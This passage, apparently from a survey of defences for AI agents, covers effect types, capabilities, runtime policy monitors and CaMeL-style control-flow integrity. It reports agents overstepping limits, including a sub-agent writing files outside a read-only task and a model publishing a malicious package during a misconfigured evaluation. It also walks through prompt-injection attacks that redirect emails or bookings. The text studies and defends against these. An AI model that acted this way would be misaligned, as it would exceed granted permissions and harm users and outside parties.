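The plan runs as usual until the last line. The handler then prints the address and the summary and resumes the plan, which finishes as if it had sent the email. The plan's code does not change, so a developer can test exactly what will run in production. *$\lambda_A$* (2026), which presents a small formal language for composing agents, proposes the same substitution for model calls, with a production handler that queries the real service and a test handler that returns prepared answers. *Composable Effect Handling for Programming LLM-integrated Scripts* (2025) provides a stack of handlers for scripts that call language models. Each handler specifies which operations it handles and how.

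A dry run is only as realistic as the results its handlers supply. In one of Bauer and Pretnar's examples, a handler returns 1 whenever the program reads a memory cell, whatever the cell contains, and the program continues calculating with that value. The preview above always reports success, so it cannot show what the plan would do if the mail server refused the message.

Handlers also change the type. If a piece of code has row ε, and a handler intercepts the operations in *H* and has effects ε*ₕ* of its own, then the row of the whole is

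(ε \ *H*) ∪ ε*ₕ*.

In the dry run, Console.print replaces Email.send in the row. Bauer and Pretnar consider removing effects in this way an important feature of their system, because it lets a compiler recognise that code which uses memory only internally has no externally observable effect. Removing Email.send is also accurate for the contract plan, because no email leaves the machine.

A person checking an agent may still want to know that the plan asked to send an email. Lucassen had encountered a version of this conflict with data structures that reorganise themselves internally. Programmers would like the compiler to ignore such changes, but a compiler that runs code in parallel has to take them into account, and Lucassen found no general solution.

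### Keeping a record of requests

*ETAS* keeps two records. The row lists operations that may reach the host, the software that actually carries them out. A separate summary lists what the program may request, in order, including requests that a handler intercepts. The compiler's statements become

Γ ⊢ *e* : τ ! ε ▷ *A*,

where *A* is a pattern that describes possible sequences of requests. A semicolon means "then", ⊔ means "or", a star means any number of repetitions, and 1 means no request at all. The contract plan has the summary read; query; query; send, in which both model queries are visible.

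Type systems that take order into account are older than *ETAS*. Gordon gives a general algebra for them and applies it to systems that track which locks a program holds before and after each step. Unlike these earlier systems, *ETAS* keeps requests in the summary when a handler intercepts them. If the code inside a handler has summary *A* and the handler makes requests *Aₕ*, the combined summary covers every way of interleaving *A* with any number of repetitions of *Aₕ*. It also covers every partial sequence, because the handler may stop early.

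The worked example is a workflow for reviewing code. A reviewer agent reads a repository and proposes a patch, and the main program asks a person to approve it. In simplified form, the step that applies the patch is:

```
flow apply(patch):
    if perform Approval.request(patch):
        perform Repo.apply(patch)
```

The effect row of `apply` contains Approval.request and Repo.apply. Its summary is *g*; (1 ⊔ *w*), where *g* is the approval request and *w* is the write, because the write happens only if the person agrees. In this workflow, the reviewer may request only model queries and reads, and an approval request must come before any write. The developer can run `apply` under a handler called DryRun, which intercepts the write and leaves the files unchanged.

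Two small edits break these rules without changing any row:

- Someone adds a write inside the reviewer and wraps it in DryRun. The handler removes Repo.apply from the reviewer's row, which still lists only reading. The summary now contains *w*, which the reviewer's rule forbids.
- Someone moves the write in front of the approval request. The row has the same two members as before, but the summary now begins with *w*.

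Neither edit changes a file while DryRun is in place. The second is more dangerous because a workflow that had passed a dry run would write without approval once someone removed the handler.

### Proof, rejection or a residual monitor

The compiler turns the approval rule into a finite automaton, the kind of monitor that Schneider used to describe enforceable policies. The automaton has three states: Start, Approved and Violation. An approval request moves it from Start to Approved, while a write moves it from Start to Violation. Approved allows further requests of either kind, and the automaton cannot leave Violation.

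A monitor would move through these states one request at a time during a run. The compiler instead computes every state that the automaton could be in after any sequence the summary allows. There are three possible outcomes:

| Summary | Possible sequences | States reached | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g*; (1 ⊔ *w*) | *g* or *gw* | Approved | proved, no monitor needed |
| *w*; *g* | *wg* | Violation | rejected |
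| (*g*; *w*) ⊔ (*w*; *g*) | *gw* or *wg* | Approved, Violation | accepted with a residual monitor |

The last case can arise when the order depends on a value that exists only at run time. The compiler then accepts the program but attaches the automaton to it, and the monitor checks each request before any handler or the host receives it. If the program takes the wrong branch, the monitor stops it at the write.

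A program that compiles may therefore still halt after carrying out only some of a task's actions. A developer who cannot tolerate half-finished tasks would have to treat every residual monitor as a failed check and rewrite the program until the compiler can prove the rule.

The approval rule is also weaker than it sounds. Written as a pattern, it permits either no requests or *g*; (*g* ⊔ *w*)\*. One approval request is enough for any number of later writes, and the rule is satisfied even if the person answers no. In `apply`, the `if` checks the answer. The static proof covers only the order of requests, so the host has to check the actual arguments and the history of the run to verify that the person consented to this particular patch.

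### What the soundness theorem assumes

The central theorem of *ETAS* is that the two records are accurate upper bounds. In any finite run of a program with row ε and summary *A*, the requests made so far form the beginning of some sequence that *A* allows, and every operation the host has carried out is in ε. *ETAS* also proves that a rule's automaton blocks every forbidden request from a program running under it, and that removing the automaton makes no difference when the compiler has proved the rule.

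These results hold for any model reply in the expected format. An attacker who controls the reply can change which permitted branch the program takes or what an email says, but cannot add a request that the summary excludes.

The theorems assume complete mediation and that the host's basic operations have no unreported effects. The copy that `read_file` leaves behind violates the second assumption, so the proof does not cover it.

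The small safety evaluation used the controller of a coding agent called Nomo, which decides which files to read or search. The controller has 1,417 lines of code in 24 files. Handlers supplied prepared model replies and tool results in 10 scenarios, 4 meant to finish normally and 6 meant to end in a refusal, and all 10 behaved as expected. In a separate test of six short programs, the compiler accepted the 2 valid ones and rejected the 4 that contained a deliberate error: a missing approval, a late approval, a forbidden write behind a handler, and a write outside the declared row.

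This shows little more than that the checks work on the cases they were designed for. The language's designers chose the errors, and the tests involved no live model or attacker. Even if the four errors had been a random sample of realistic mistakes, a compiler that caught only half of such mistakes would reject all four about one time in sixteen. The tests also did not measure the rate of false alarms on code written by other people.

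A larger test compared the rule automata with an independent program that checks the rules directly. The two agreed on all 419,712 combinations of 384 rules with sequences of up to six requests. This is good evidence that the automata match the rules, but it does not test the analysis of real programs. The compiler is stricter than the formal system about the forbidden write behind a handler. It rejects the program, whereas the formal system would leave a residual monitor because its summary allows for the request never happening.

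### Effects that nobody declared

Four incidents serve as motivation for the design, and effect types would have helped with them to different degrees.

A user of Codex reported that a sub-agent assigned a read-only review had called an image-generation tool and saved an unrelated picture outside the repository. No files in the repository had changed, so checking only those files would have missed the problem. With effect types, the compiler could have rejected a read-only agent whose tool list included an image generator, but only if the generator's declared effects included writing files.

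Another agent, Goose, let a parent session require approval for sensitive tools, but a child agent started by the parent ran in automatic mode and used such a tool without requesting approval. In *ETAS*, the caller's summary includes the called function's requests, and the caller's monitor stays active during the call, so the parent's rule would also cover the child.

A user of the coding tool aider wanted to look at a patch before applying it, but the option that showed the changes also modified the files, and adding the dry-run option produced no patch. An effect handler could address this by printing the patch instead of writing it.

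The remaining incident is harder to prevent with types. In a cybersecurity evaluation, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the environment to the open internet. Anthropic found four incidents of this kind, all in evaluations built by the same partner. In the one that *ETAS* describes, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to the public Python package index, and the package affected outside users. A dry-run handler protects outside systems only if every route to them passes through the handler. If an agent can start other programs on a connected machine, the network configuration has to block their access to outside systems, and no compiler checks that configuration.

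### Checking agent skills in layers

A skill is a set of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Its manifest can list the permissions it needs, such as `net.egress` for network access. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, proposes checking skills against these lists with three methods before use and an audit while they run. Each is meant to cover what another leaves open:

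| Check | What it examines | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Script analysis | every effect that the skill's scripts could have | tool calls that the model makes itself |
| Typed gate | the permission that each tool call requires | what a script does during a permitted call |
| Session search | whether a session up to a fixed length could change something without an approved entry in the log | longer sessions |
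| Runtime audit | whether actual changes match the approved entries in the log | harm that needs no undeclared permission |

The script analysis is an effect system for existing languages. It maps each library function to a permission, so opening a file for writing in Python counts as a file write. If a script builds code from text and runs it, the analysis treats the script as able to do anything. It treats other programs that a script starts the same way, unless it has analysed them too.

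Metere illustrates the method with a skill that fetches a web page and summarises it. The manifest declared network access to one domain and read access to a cache folder, but the analysis found that the script also wrote to the cache. Like the stray copy of the contract, this write was an undeclared effect, and the analysis could find it because the script's source code was available. The operator can add write permission to the manifest or change the script.

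Despite its name, the typed gate works much like a runtime monitor. A model's tool calls do not exist until the agent runs, so no compiler can reject them in advance. The types can guarantee that every call the model makes to a real tool passes through the gate. In the published code, the gate checks each call as it arrives and raises an error if the manifest does not include the permission.

Metere's argument shows that if all the checks succeed, every action the system carries out uses only permissions the manifest declared. He states the result for every permission that appears in a session, which is too strong, because his definition also counts calls that the gate refuses, and nothing in the scheme stops a model from requesting an undeclared permission.

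The published code is also weaker than the methods in the paper. By default, it scans scripts with text patterns, although the theorem about script analysis requires an analyser that never misses an effect. The patterns can miss a script that uses a networking library they don't cover. The session search tries every sequence of calls. With up to ten permissions and eight calls, there are at most about 214 million sequences, which Metere considers manageable. The worked example has three permissions and sessions of 100 calls, or about 10⁶⁰ sequences. It relies on Z3, a program that solves logical constraints without listing every case. The code passes its 53 unit tests, but these do not measure how many undeclared effects it would find in skills written by other people.

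Metere acknowledges that some harms get past all four checks. The model can reveal something sensitive in an ordinary reply, which requires no permission. A file can change between approval and writing. An attacker can persuade or force the operator to approve a call.

### What an effect row leaves out

An effect row includes Email.send whichever address the model extracts, so it cannot determine which Bob receives the contract summary. Lucassen faced the same problem with memory. He considered listing the exact locations a program writes to, but a program usually obtains its memory while running, so the compiler does not know the locations in advance. He instead used named regions, each standing for a set of locations. Metere's file paths and domain patterns serve a similar purpose for agents, and a developer could likewise declare an operation that sends email only within the company. The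 address would still need a runtime check, since an ordinary type guarantees only that the model's reply has the form of an email address.

Whoever defines the operations decides how detailed their effects are. The effect system that *$\lambda_A$* proposes as future work gives every tool call the same effect, `io`, so a plan that reads the contract gets the same effect as one that emails it to a stranger.

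A row also does not record how often an operation happens. A loop that sends a thousand emails has the same row as a single call. The ordered summaries in *ETAS* keep more information, and a finite automaton could enforce a small fixed limit. However, the language's rules for requests can only allow operations, forbid them or put them in order, so a developer cannot use them to limit an agent to one email.

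The effect row also doesn't record why an action happens. If the agent emails Bob only when the contract contains a termination clause, the row combines the effects of both branches. This hides the implicit flow, in which Bob can learn about the clause from whether he receives the email. The row also doesn't record whether the email's text came from the contract or from a harmless source. Tracking that requires labels on the values.

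Finally, the compiler has to trust the declared effects of external programs. It can check a function's declaration against its source code, but for a tool on another company's server it has only the declaration. The proofs in *$\lambda_A$* also assume that every model and tool call returns a result, but real calls can fail when a service times out or limits the rate of requests.

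## Limiting what an agent can reach with capabilities

An effect row can show that a plan may send email, but not that it may send email only to Bob. Capabilities control access to individual resources. A capability is an unforgeable value that names a resource, such as a file or a mailbox, and gives its holder the right to use it. An agent whose only capabilities are for the contract and Bob's mailbox can read only that file and write only to Bob.

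The idea dates from the time-sharing computers of the 1960s, which ran many people's programs at once and had to stop them from interfering with each other. In *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*, Dennis and Van Horn (1966) gave each computation a list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to an object, such as a segment of memory, and listed the actions the computation could perform on it, such as reading but not writing. A program used an entry by giving its position in the list. Programs could change the list only through the supervisor, the trusted core of the system, so they could not gain a right by inventing an entry.

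### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the incident that convinced him capabilities were necessary. Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, had a compiler that recorded usage statistics in a file in its own system directory. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

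The compiler had two sets of rights, its own and the user's, and no way to specify which set applied to which file. None of the obvious fixes worked well. Rejecting every file name in the system directory would have blocked some legitimate requests, and a list of sensitive files would have needed updating whenever someone added another sensitive file. Tymshare introduced a system call for switching between the two sets of rights, but some programs turned out to need more than two. Hardy last counted fourteen "ands" and "ors" in the rule for opening a file.

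In a capability system, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass it another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

An email assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. It has its user's right to send mail, and it takes addresses from messages that strangers wrote. In Meijer's inbox example, the attacker could not send mail from the user's account but could supply an address, just as the Tymshare user supplied a file name.

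### Permission lists and references

The usual alternative to capabilities is an access control list, which records who may use each resource. Many people considered the two equivalent because both can be read off the same table, with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that this table leaves out how rights change over time and how programs refer to resources.

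Under an access control list, a program refers to a file by name, which is text anyone can write, and the system checks whether the program may open it. The program never selects which right it is using, which Miller and colleagues call ambient authority. In practice, these lists grant rights to user accounts rather than to individual running programs, so a program usually runs with all of its user's rights. This conflicts with the principle of least privilege, which holds that every component should have only the rights its task requires. Capability systems can give each running program its own set of rights.

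Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved that access control and object capabilities are fundamentally different (*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, 2016).

Claude Code's permission rules are set for the agent rather than for each file, but they still rely on ambient authority. The model supplies a path or command as text, and the harness compares that text with the rules.

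Object capabilities remove the lookup. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) builds on the references that object-oriented programs already use, which identify an object and let the holder send it messages. If objects can affect one another only through references, then holding a reference to an object is the permission to use it. Many languages don't meet this condition. C++ lets a program turn an integer into a pointer, and Java has global variables through which objects can interact without holding references to each other.

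Where the condition holds, an object can obtain a reference in only four ways:

- It has the reference when the program starts.
- It creates the other object.
- Its own creator gives it the reference.
- An object that already holds references to both introduces them.

Miller sums this up as "only connectivity begets connectivity". A checker can therefore follow references outwards from an agent to find an upper limit on what the agent could ever reach. Working out exactly what the agent will reach is intractable because it depends on how every object in between behaves, so a safe analysis has to over-approximate.

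A plain reference to a resource gives full and permanent access to it. An owner who wants to limit that access can instead hand over a forwarder, a small object that passes messages on to the resource. In the caretaker pattern, which Redell described in 1974, the owner keeps a separate switch that turns the forwarder off. Other forwarders let only certain messages through. A harness could give the agent a forwarder that sends mail only to Bob, and switch it off when the task ends.

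Forwarders also complicate audits. An agent with such a forwarder can cause mail to be sent without having direct permission to use the mail server, so it would not appear on a list of programs with that permission. Miller distinguishes permission, which is direct access, from authority, which includes everything an object can cause through others.

A language model outputs only text, and any text can be forged. In Miller's model, anyone who can work out a piece of data, such as a number, can have it. An API key in a prompt is data in this sense, and the agent can leak it in any message it writes. The harness therefore has to hold the actual capabilities, while the model refers to them by variable names in code, much as the programs of the 1960s referred to theirs by position in a list.

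### Capture sets and pure functions

Capability systems have traditionally enforced their rules as the program runs. If a program needs a capability it doesn't have, it may fail halfway through its task. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, move much of this checking to the compiler. Their system, TACIT, has agents write their actions in Scala 3, a programming language with an experimental feature called capture checking. (CaMeL also uses the word "capabilities", but for labels attached to data.)

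The compiler can also verify that a function holds no capabilities. Without types that track this, a component that receives a function from an agent cannot check whether the function contains a hidden network connection.

The compiler records capabilities in a capture set. The type `T^{a, b}` describes a value of type `T` that can use at most the capabilities `a` and `b`. A function that writes a string to a file `f` has the type

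`String ->{f} Unit`,

where `Unit` means that it returns no useful value. The set is an over-approximation, so `f` appears in it even if the function writes to the file only in rare cases. Code that expects a larger set will accept a value with a smaller one, but not the reverse:

`T <: T^{a} <: T^{a, b}`.

Here `<:` means "can stand in for". A function with an empty capture set is pure, and its type has a plain arrow, as in `String -> Unit`. It can calculate with its input, but it cannot write a file or contact a server, because it has no capability for either.

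These guarantees require a language in which code cannot hide or invent capabilities. TACIT compiles all agent code in a safe mode that bans unchecked type conversions and reflection. Reflection lets a program inspect and call its own parts in ways the compiler cannot follow. Agent code can access files, other programs and the network only through TACIT's own library. Library authors can exempt a module from safe mode after verifying it themselves, so an error in an exempted module could undermine these guarantees.

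The agent needs no changes. It connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to offer tools to agents, and submits snippets of Scala. The compiler checks each snippet, and an interpreter runs those that pass. Odersky and colleagues treat the cloud model that writes the code as a possible attacker. They trust the compiler, the library, the software that runs the code and, optionally, a local language model for handling secrets.

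### The wrapper, the block and the two channels

TACIT's operator can mark folders as classified. Reading a file in one of these folders returns its text in a wrapper, `Classified[String]`. The wrapper's `map` method applies a function to the hidden text and wraps the result, but it accepts only pure functions. Unwrapping the text requires a capability that the agent does not have.

The agent obtains ordinary permissions for the length of a block of code. A call to `requestFileSystem` creates a capability for one folder and passes it to the block, and the capability expires when the block finishes. If the agent tries to keep its access by returning a function that reads a file later, the compiler rejects the code, because the function's type includes the capability and the type of the block's result is not allowed to mention it.

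The library enforces the folder limit at runtime, raising an error if the code requests a path outside the folder. It enforces permissions for network hosts and external commands in the same way, checking each request against a list of allowed names.

TACIT also has two output channels. One returns text to the agent, and therefore to the cloud model, and the other goes only to the user's screen. Both carry the same text, except that the agent receives each classified value as a row of asterisks.

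The following snippet, adapted from an example in the paper, reads and summarises a classified contract:

```
val summary = requestFileSystem("/contracts") {
    val contract = readClassified("/contracts/acme.txt")
    chat("Summarise this contract", contract)
}
println(summary)
```

The compiler accepts it. `readClassified` returns wrapped text, and `chat` sends that text to the trusted local model, which returns a wrapped summary. The block can return the summary because the summary contains no capability. When the last line prints the summary, the user sees its text, but the agent receives asterisks. The agent can still work with the summary in later turns, for example by counting its characters with `map`, but the count will also be classified.

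Now suppose the agent tries to print the contract from inside `map`:

```
requestFileSystem("/contracts") {
    val contract = readClassified("/contracts/acme.txt")
    contract.map { text => println(text) }
}
```

Printing requires an output capability, which we can call `io`, so the compiler infers the type `String ->{io} Unit` for the function in the third line. But `map` requires a function with an empty capture set, so the compiler reports a type error before the snippet opens the file. The agent can read the error message and try again. The benchmark programs included a very similar attempt to print a GitHub key.

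The rule can also raise false alarms. In another benchmark program, the agent used `map` to write classified text to a file in a folder called `secrets`. The compiler rejected this because the function held a file capability, even though the destination may have been protected too. TACIT's library has a separate function for writing classified text to classified files.

The contract plan also needs a way to email the classified summary to Bob, because a function that sends ordinary text will not accept it. Someone would have to add a function that sends classified text to approved recipients, and the types would not determine whether Bob should be one of them.

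### Leaks with and without the wrapper

To test the wrapper, Odersky and colleagues set up a software project with a secret folder that held API keys, a database and classified documents. They paired 12 ordinary user tasks with 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user asked for secrets, either directly or while posing as someone with authority, such as a system administrator. They ran each model through all 131 trials both with and without the wrapper. A trial counted as clean if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

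| Model | Wrapper | Clean injection trials | Clean malicious requests | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | on | 120 of 120 | 11 of 11 | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | off | 120 of 120 | 9 of 11 | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | on | 120 of 120 | 11 of 11 | 90.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | off | 117 of 120 | 3 of 11 | 88.3% |

With the wrapper on, neither model leaked anything. Without it, 98.5% of Claude's trials and 91.6% of MiniMax's had no leaks, and the two models leaked 13 times in total. Ten of those leaks came from malicious requests, and MiniMax kept the secrets safe in only 27.3% of its trials with such requests.

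The injections were a weak test of the wrapper because Claude resisted all of them unaided. Zero leaks in 131 trials is by itself compatible with a true leak rate of about 2%. The stronger argument for TACIT is that the compiler applies the same rule whichever model writes the code. The base type system has machine-checked proofs of soundness, but Odersky and colleagues have not yet extended them to safe mode.

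Claude completed fewer tasks without the wrapper, even though the wrapper restricts its actions. Without it, Claude often ran out of time or turns, and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection instead of finishing. The researchers suspect their setup caused part of the difference.

### The cost of writing typed code

The researchers also tested whether agents perform worse when they have to write Scala. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, they compared TACIT with ordinary tool calls over ten runs of each task. All three models scored slightly higher with Scala in both settings. The gains ranged from 0.8 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2 on airline tasks (57.8% to 58.6%) to 3.7 points for gpt-oss-120b on shop tasks (53.3% to 57.0%). MiniMax M2.5 improved from 58.4% to 61.0% on airline tasks and from 75.1% to 77.5% on shop tasks.

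Odersky and colleagues credit the structured results and the compiler's error messages. Another possible reason is that code can combine several calls in one step. The published airline and shop functions list no capabilities, so this comparison mostly measures the effect of writing typed code.

Agents had to use the file and command permissions to fix bugs in SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs. MiniMax fixed 41.7% of the bugs with TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tools, a difference of five bugs.

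Compiler errors were rare on τ²-bench. Depending on the model and setting, between 0.32% and 7.93% of snippets needed another attempt, and those snippets averaged 1.06 to 1.39 retries. Compiling a snippet usually took less than a second.

### The AgentDojo results

AgentDojo is a widely used benchmark for prompt injection, with simulated tools for banking, office work, Slack and travel. Odersky and colleagues ran TACIT on all four domains with two models and compared its results with CaMeL's published figures. In 1,926 trials of TACIT, one attack succeeded, and one also succeeded against CaMeL. The successful attack on TACIT planted a recommendation for a different hotel in some reviews. The agent booked the hotel the user wanted but quoted the reviews in its answer, and the benchmark counted any mention of the other hotel as a success for the attacker.

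The paper describes the two systems' task completion as comparable, but the figures in its appendix vary widely:

| Domain | Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | o4-mini-high, CaMeL | o4-mini-high, TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Office work | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

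With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed far fewer office and Slack tasks than CaMeL. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL completed almost no travel tasks. The comparison includes no runs without a defense, so it doesn't show how many attacks either system stopped.

It is also unclear how much the type system contributed here. Functions such as `sendMoney` require no capability in the published code, and according to the agent's instructions, side effects inside `map` run immediately. The AgentDojo version therefore seems to allow actions inside `map` that the main design would forbid. The wrapper still hides most untrusted text from the model that writes the code, which would stop many injections even without a purity rule.

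### What the type checker leaves open

TACIT does not check whether an agent's work is correct. A summary can misstate the contract without using any forbidden capability. TACIT also does not cover information that leaks through timing or termination. For example, a pure function could take longer when the contract contains a particular clause, and an observer could infer the clause from the delay.

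Commands that run outside Scala are a larger practical gap, because the compiler can't control what an approved program does once the library starts it. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only narrow commands, such as one that shows changes to a set of files, and adding a sandbox for sensitive work.

Someone also has to mark the right data as classified. If a secret price is in an unmarked file, the agent receives it as ordinary text.

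### Checking each call against a policy

A developer can restrict an agent without asking it to write typed code. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a runtime monitor between the agent and its tools. The monitor enforces a policy made of rules that allow or forbid a tool, with conditions on its arguments. For example, a rule might allow a Slack message only if its recipient is `alice`. Rules that forbid a call take precedence, and the monitor blocks any call that no rule allows.

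One language model writes the initial policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the task proceeds. In the paper's main example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. The initial policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's own Slack account. The policy model proposes adding the tools for this, which requires approval.
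3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the policy model restricts messages to that name. This change takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the policy model proposes allowing this, the change again requires approval.

Progent decides which changes require approval without relying on a language model. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. A change from *P* to *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

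*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

For each tool, a constraint solver searches for arguments that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. The set of permitted calls therefore cannot grow without approval. This static check on the policy covers every possible call, while the rest of the system checks calls one at a time.

In tests with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on how many tasks the agent completed. On Agent Security Bench, another benchmark for attacks on agents, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there used malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools.

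In these runs, the researchers had every expansion approved automatically to imitate a careless user. The guarantee about growing permissions therefore did not apply, and the low rates depended on the policy model's judgement. The initial policy, without updates, reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. With manual approval, no attacks succeeded, but the researchers assumed a careful reviewer who would refuse to add a malicious address. Only 6% of policy changes needed approval, so manual review might be practical.

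*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text in a tool result can lead Progent to relax its policy. Shi and colleagues tested three attacks aimed at the policy updates, again with automatic approval, and found that they raised the attack success rate only slightly. The 2026 paper's other concerns are that people make mistakes when they write policies and that Progent does not cover harmful text in the agent's answers.

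Progent and TACIT would catch different errors in the contract plan. Progent can compare the extracted address with Bob's real one, but its rules do not track where the text of the email came from, so a secret price in the summary could leak. TACIT can prevent that leak if someone has marked the contract as classified, but its types cannot tell one valid address from another.

### Permitted actions with unintended purposes

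Every method in this section limits what an agent can do with a resource or tool, but an attack may succeed within those limits. Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that stay within the rights a task requires, such as persuading an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options. They removed two AgentDojo attacks of this kind that tried to steer the agent to a different hotel. Odersky and colleagues kept such attacks in their travel tests, so the two sets of AgentDojo results are not directly comparable.

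Capabilities solved Hardy's problem partly because the compiler's code fixed which file received the statistics and which received the debugging output. A language model that chooses its actions one at a time has no such fixed code. If it holds capabilities for the mailboxes of two people named Bob, a planted sentence could cause it to send the contract to the wrong one, using a capability that the user deliberately granted.

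## Holding an agent to its plan with control-flow integrity

When a model chooses its actions one at a time, the harness has no fixed code to enforce. One remedy is to have the model write its whole plan before it reads anything an attacker could have written, and then have the harness refuse every action outside that plan. The idea comes from control-flow integrity, a defence for compiled programs that Abadi, Budiu and colleagues described in *Control-Flow Integrity* (2005).

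### A graph of permitted jumps

A compiled program runs its instructions in order until one of them jumps elsewhere, for example to call a function or return from one. Many attacks begin with input that overflows the memory reserved for it and overwrites a stored address. The next jump that uses that address goes wherever the attacker chose, such as to a system function the program should never call.

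Abadi and colleagues analyse the program's machine code before it runs and compute a control-flow graph, whose edges are the permitted jumps. Most jumps have a constant destination, so a static check can approve them. The others, such as returns and calls through a stored address, have destinations known only at run time. For these, a rewriting tool puts an identifying number at each permitted destination and inserts a check for the expected number before each jump. If the check fails, the program aborts.

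The method combines static and dynamic checking. In *A Theory of Secure Control-Flow*, Abadi, Budiu and colleagues (2005) define control-flow integrity as execution that "dynamically follows only certain paths, in accordance with a static policy". The inserted checks are an inlined reference monitor. A final static pass verifies that they are all in place, so nobody has to trust the rewriting tool.

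The defence holds even if the attacker can change all of the program's data at any time. But it requires that the program cannot modify its own code or run data as code, and that the identifying numbers appear nowhere else in the code. On a standard set of benchmark programs, the checks increased running time by 16% on average and by 45% at worst.

### Coarse graphs, precise graphs and wrong data

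In one of the paper's examples, a function sorts list `a` and then list `b`, calling the same `sort` function both times. Because `sort` may return to the point after either call, both points carry the same number. An attacker could make the first call return to the point after the second, leaving `b` unsorted, and the check would pass. Preventing this requires a protected record of which call is in progress, known as a shadow call stack.

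A defence could use a much coarser graph, with one number for the start of every function and another for every return point. That would still stop jumps into the middle of a function, which some attacks need. Duplicating a function can make the graph more precise, because each copy can have its own set of permitted destinations.

However precise the control-flow graph is, enforcing it cannot stop a data-only deviation, in which the program follows a permitted path with the wrong values. When Abadi and colleagues examined well-known attacks by hand, they concluded that their method would have stopped all except the Nimda worm and a few like it. Those attacks used badly parsed input to make a program launch a command shell while its control flow stayed inside the graph.

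### Two models and a controller

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) carry the definition over to agents in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* An agent has control-flow integrity if its tool calls stay within a program determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The two settings correspond roughly as follows:

| Compiled program | Agent |
|---|---|
| control-flow graph | plan written from the user's request |
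| jump | move to the next tool call |
| data that an attacker may have changed | text returned by tools |
| data-only deviation | planned tool call with the wrong arguments |

The usual way to keep untrusted text out of an agent's planning goes back to Simon Willison's blog post *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which proposed a privileged model that has tools and a quarantined model that has none. Ordinary software called the controller connects them. To summarise an email, the privileged model has the controller fetch it and store the text under a name such as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The quarantined model reads the email and writes the summary, which the controller stores as `$VAR2` and displays to the user. The privileged model receives only the two names.

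Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model. He called his solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection.

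The pattern also doesn't prevent deviations that change only the data. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a flaw that Google DeepMind researchers found in the pattern. If the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, the quarantined model has to extract Bob's address from a file, and an instruction hidden in the file can make it return a different address.

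### CaMeL's interpreter, labels and policies

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025 to close this gap. It works in five steps:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python, a language that current models write well.
2. A purpose-built interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
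3. Where the plan needs information from a text, the interpreter queries the quarantined model, which has to return a value of a stated type, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches a label to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, the arguments and their labels. Nikolaou and colleagues describe these policies as Python functions that return allow or deny, along with a reason.

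The split also improves privacy. The company that hosts the privileged model receives only the user's request, and the quarantined model can be a smaller one that runs on the user's machine.

In the earlier contract plan, an attacker who wrote the message containing Bob's address cannot add a fifth line, but can hide an instruction in the message that makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The interpreter would then reach `send_email` as planned, but the call would address the contract summary to the attacker.

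The label check has to catch this. The summary inherits its readers from the contract, which, let us say, only the user and her colleagues may read. A simplified policy could be:

```
def check_send_email(to, body):
    if to.value not in body.readers:
        return deny("recipient may not read this text")
    return allow()
```

The attacker is not among the readers, so the policy denies the call, however convincing the hidden instruction was. But if the user has two colleagues called Bob and both may read the contract, the policy will accept either. If the real Bob is a client whose address appears only in the message, the policy will block the email the user wanted. CaMeL can ask the user to approve such cases. Its designers acknowledge that users who get many requests may start approving all of them, and that somebody has to write and maintain the policies.

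### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two injections succeeded in CaMeL's own evaluation on AgentDojo. In one, the user asked the agent to make a payment as instructed in a document, which the attacker had changed. The other was the hotel recommendation that also succeeded against TACIT.

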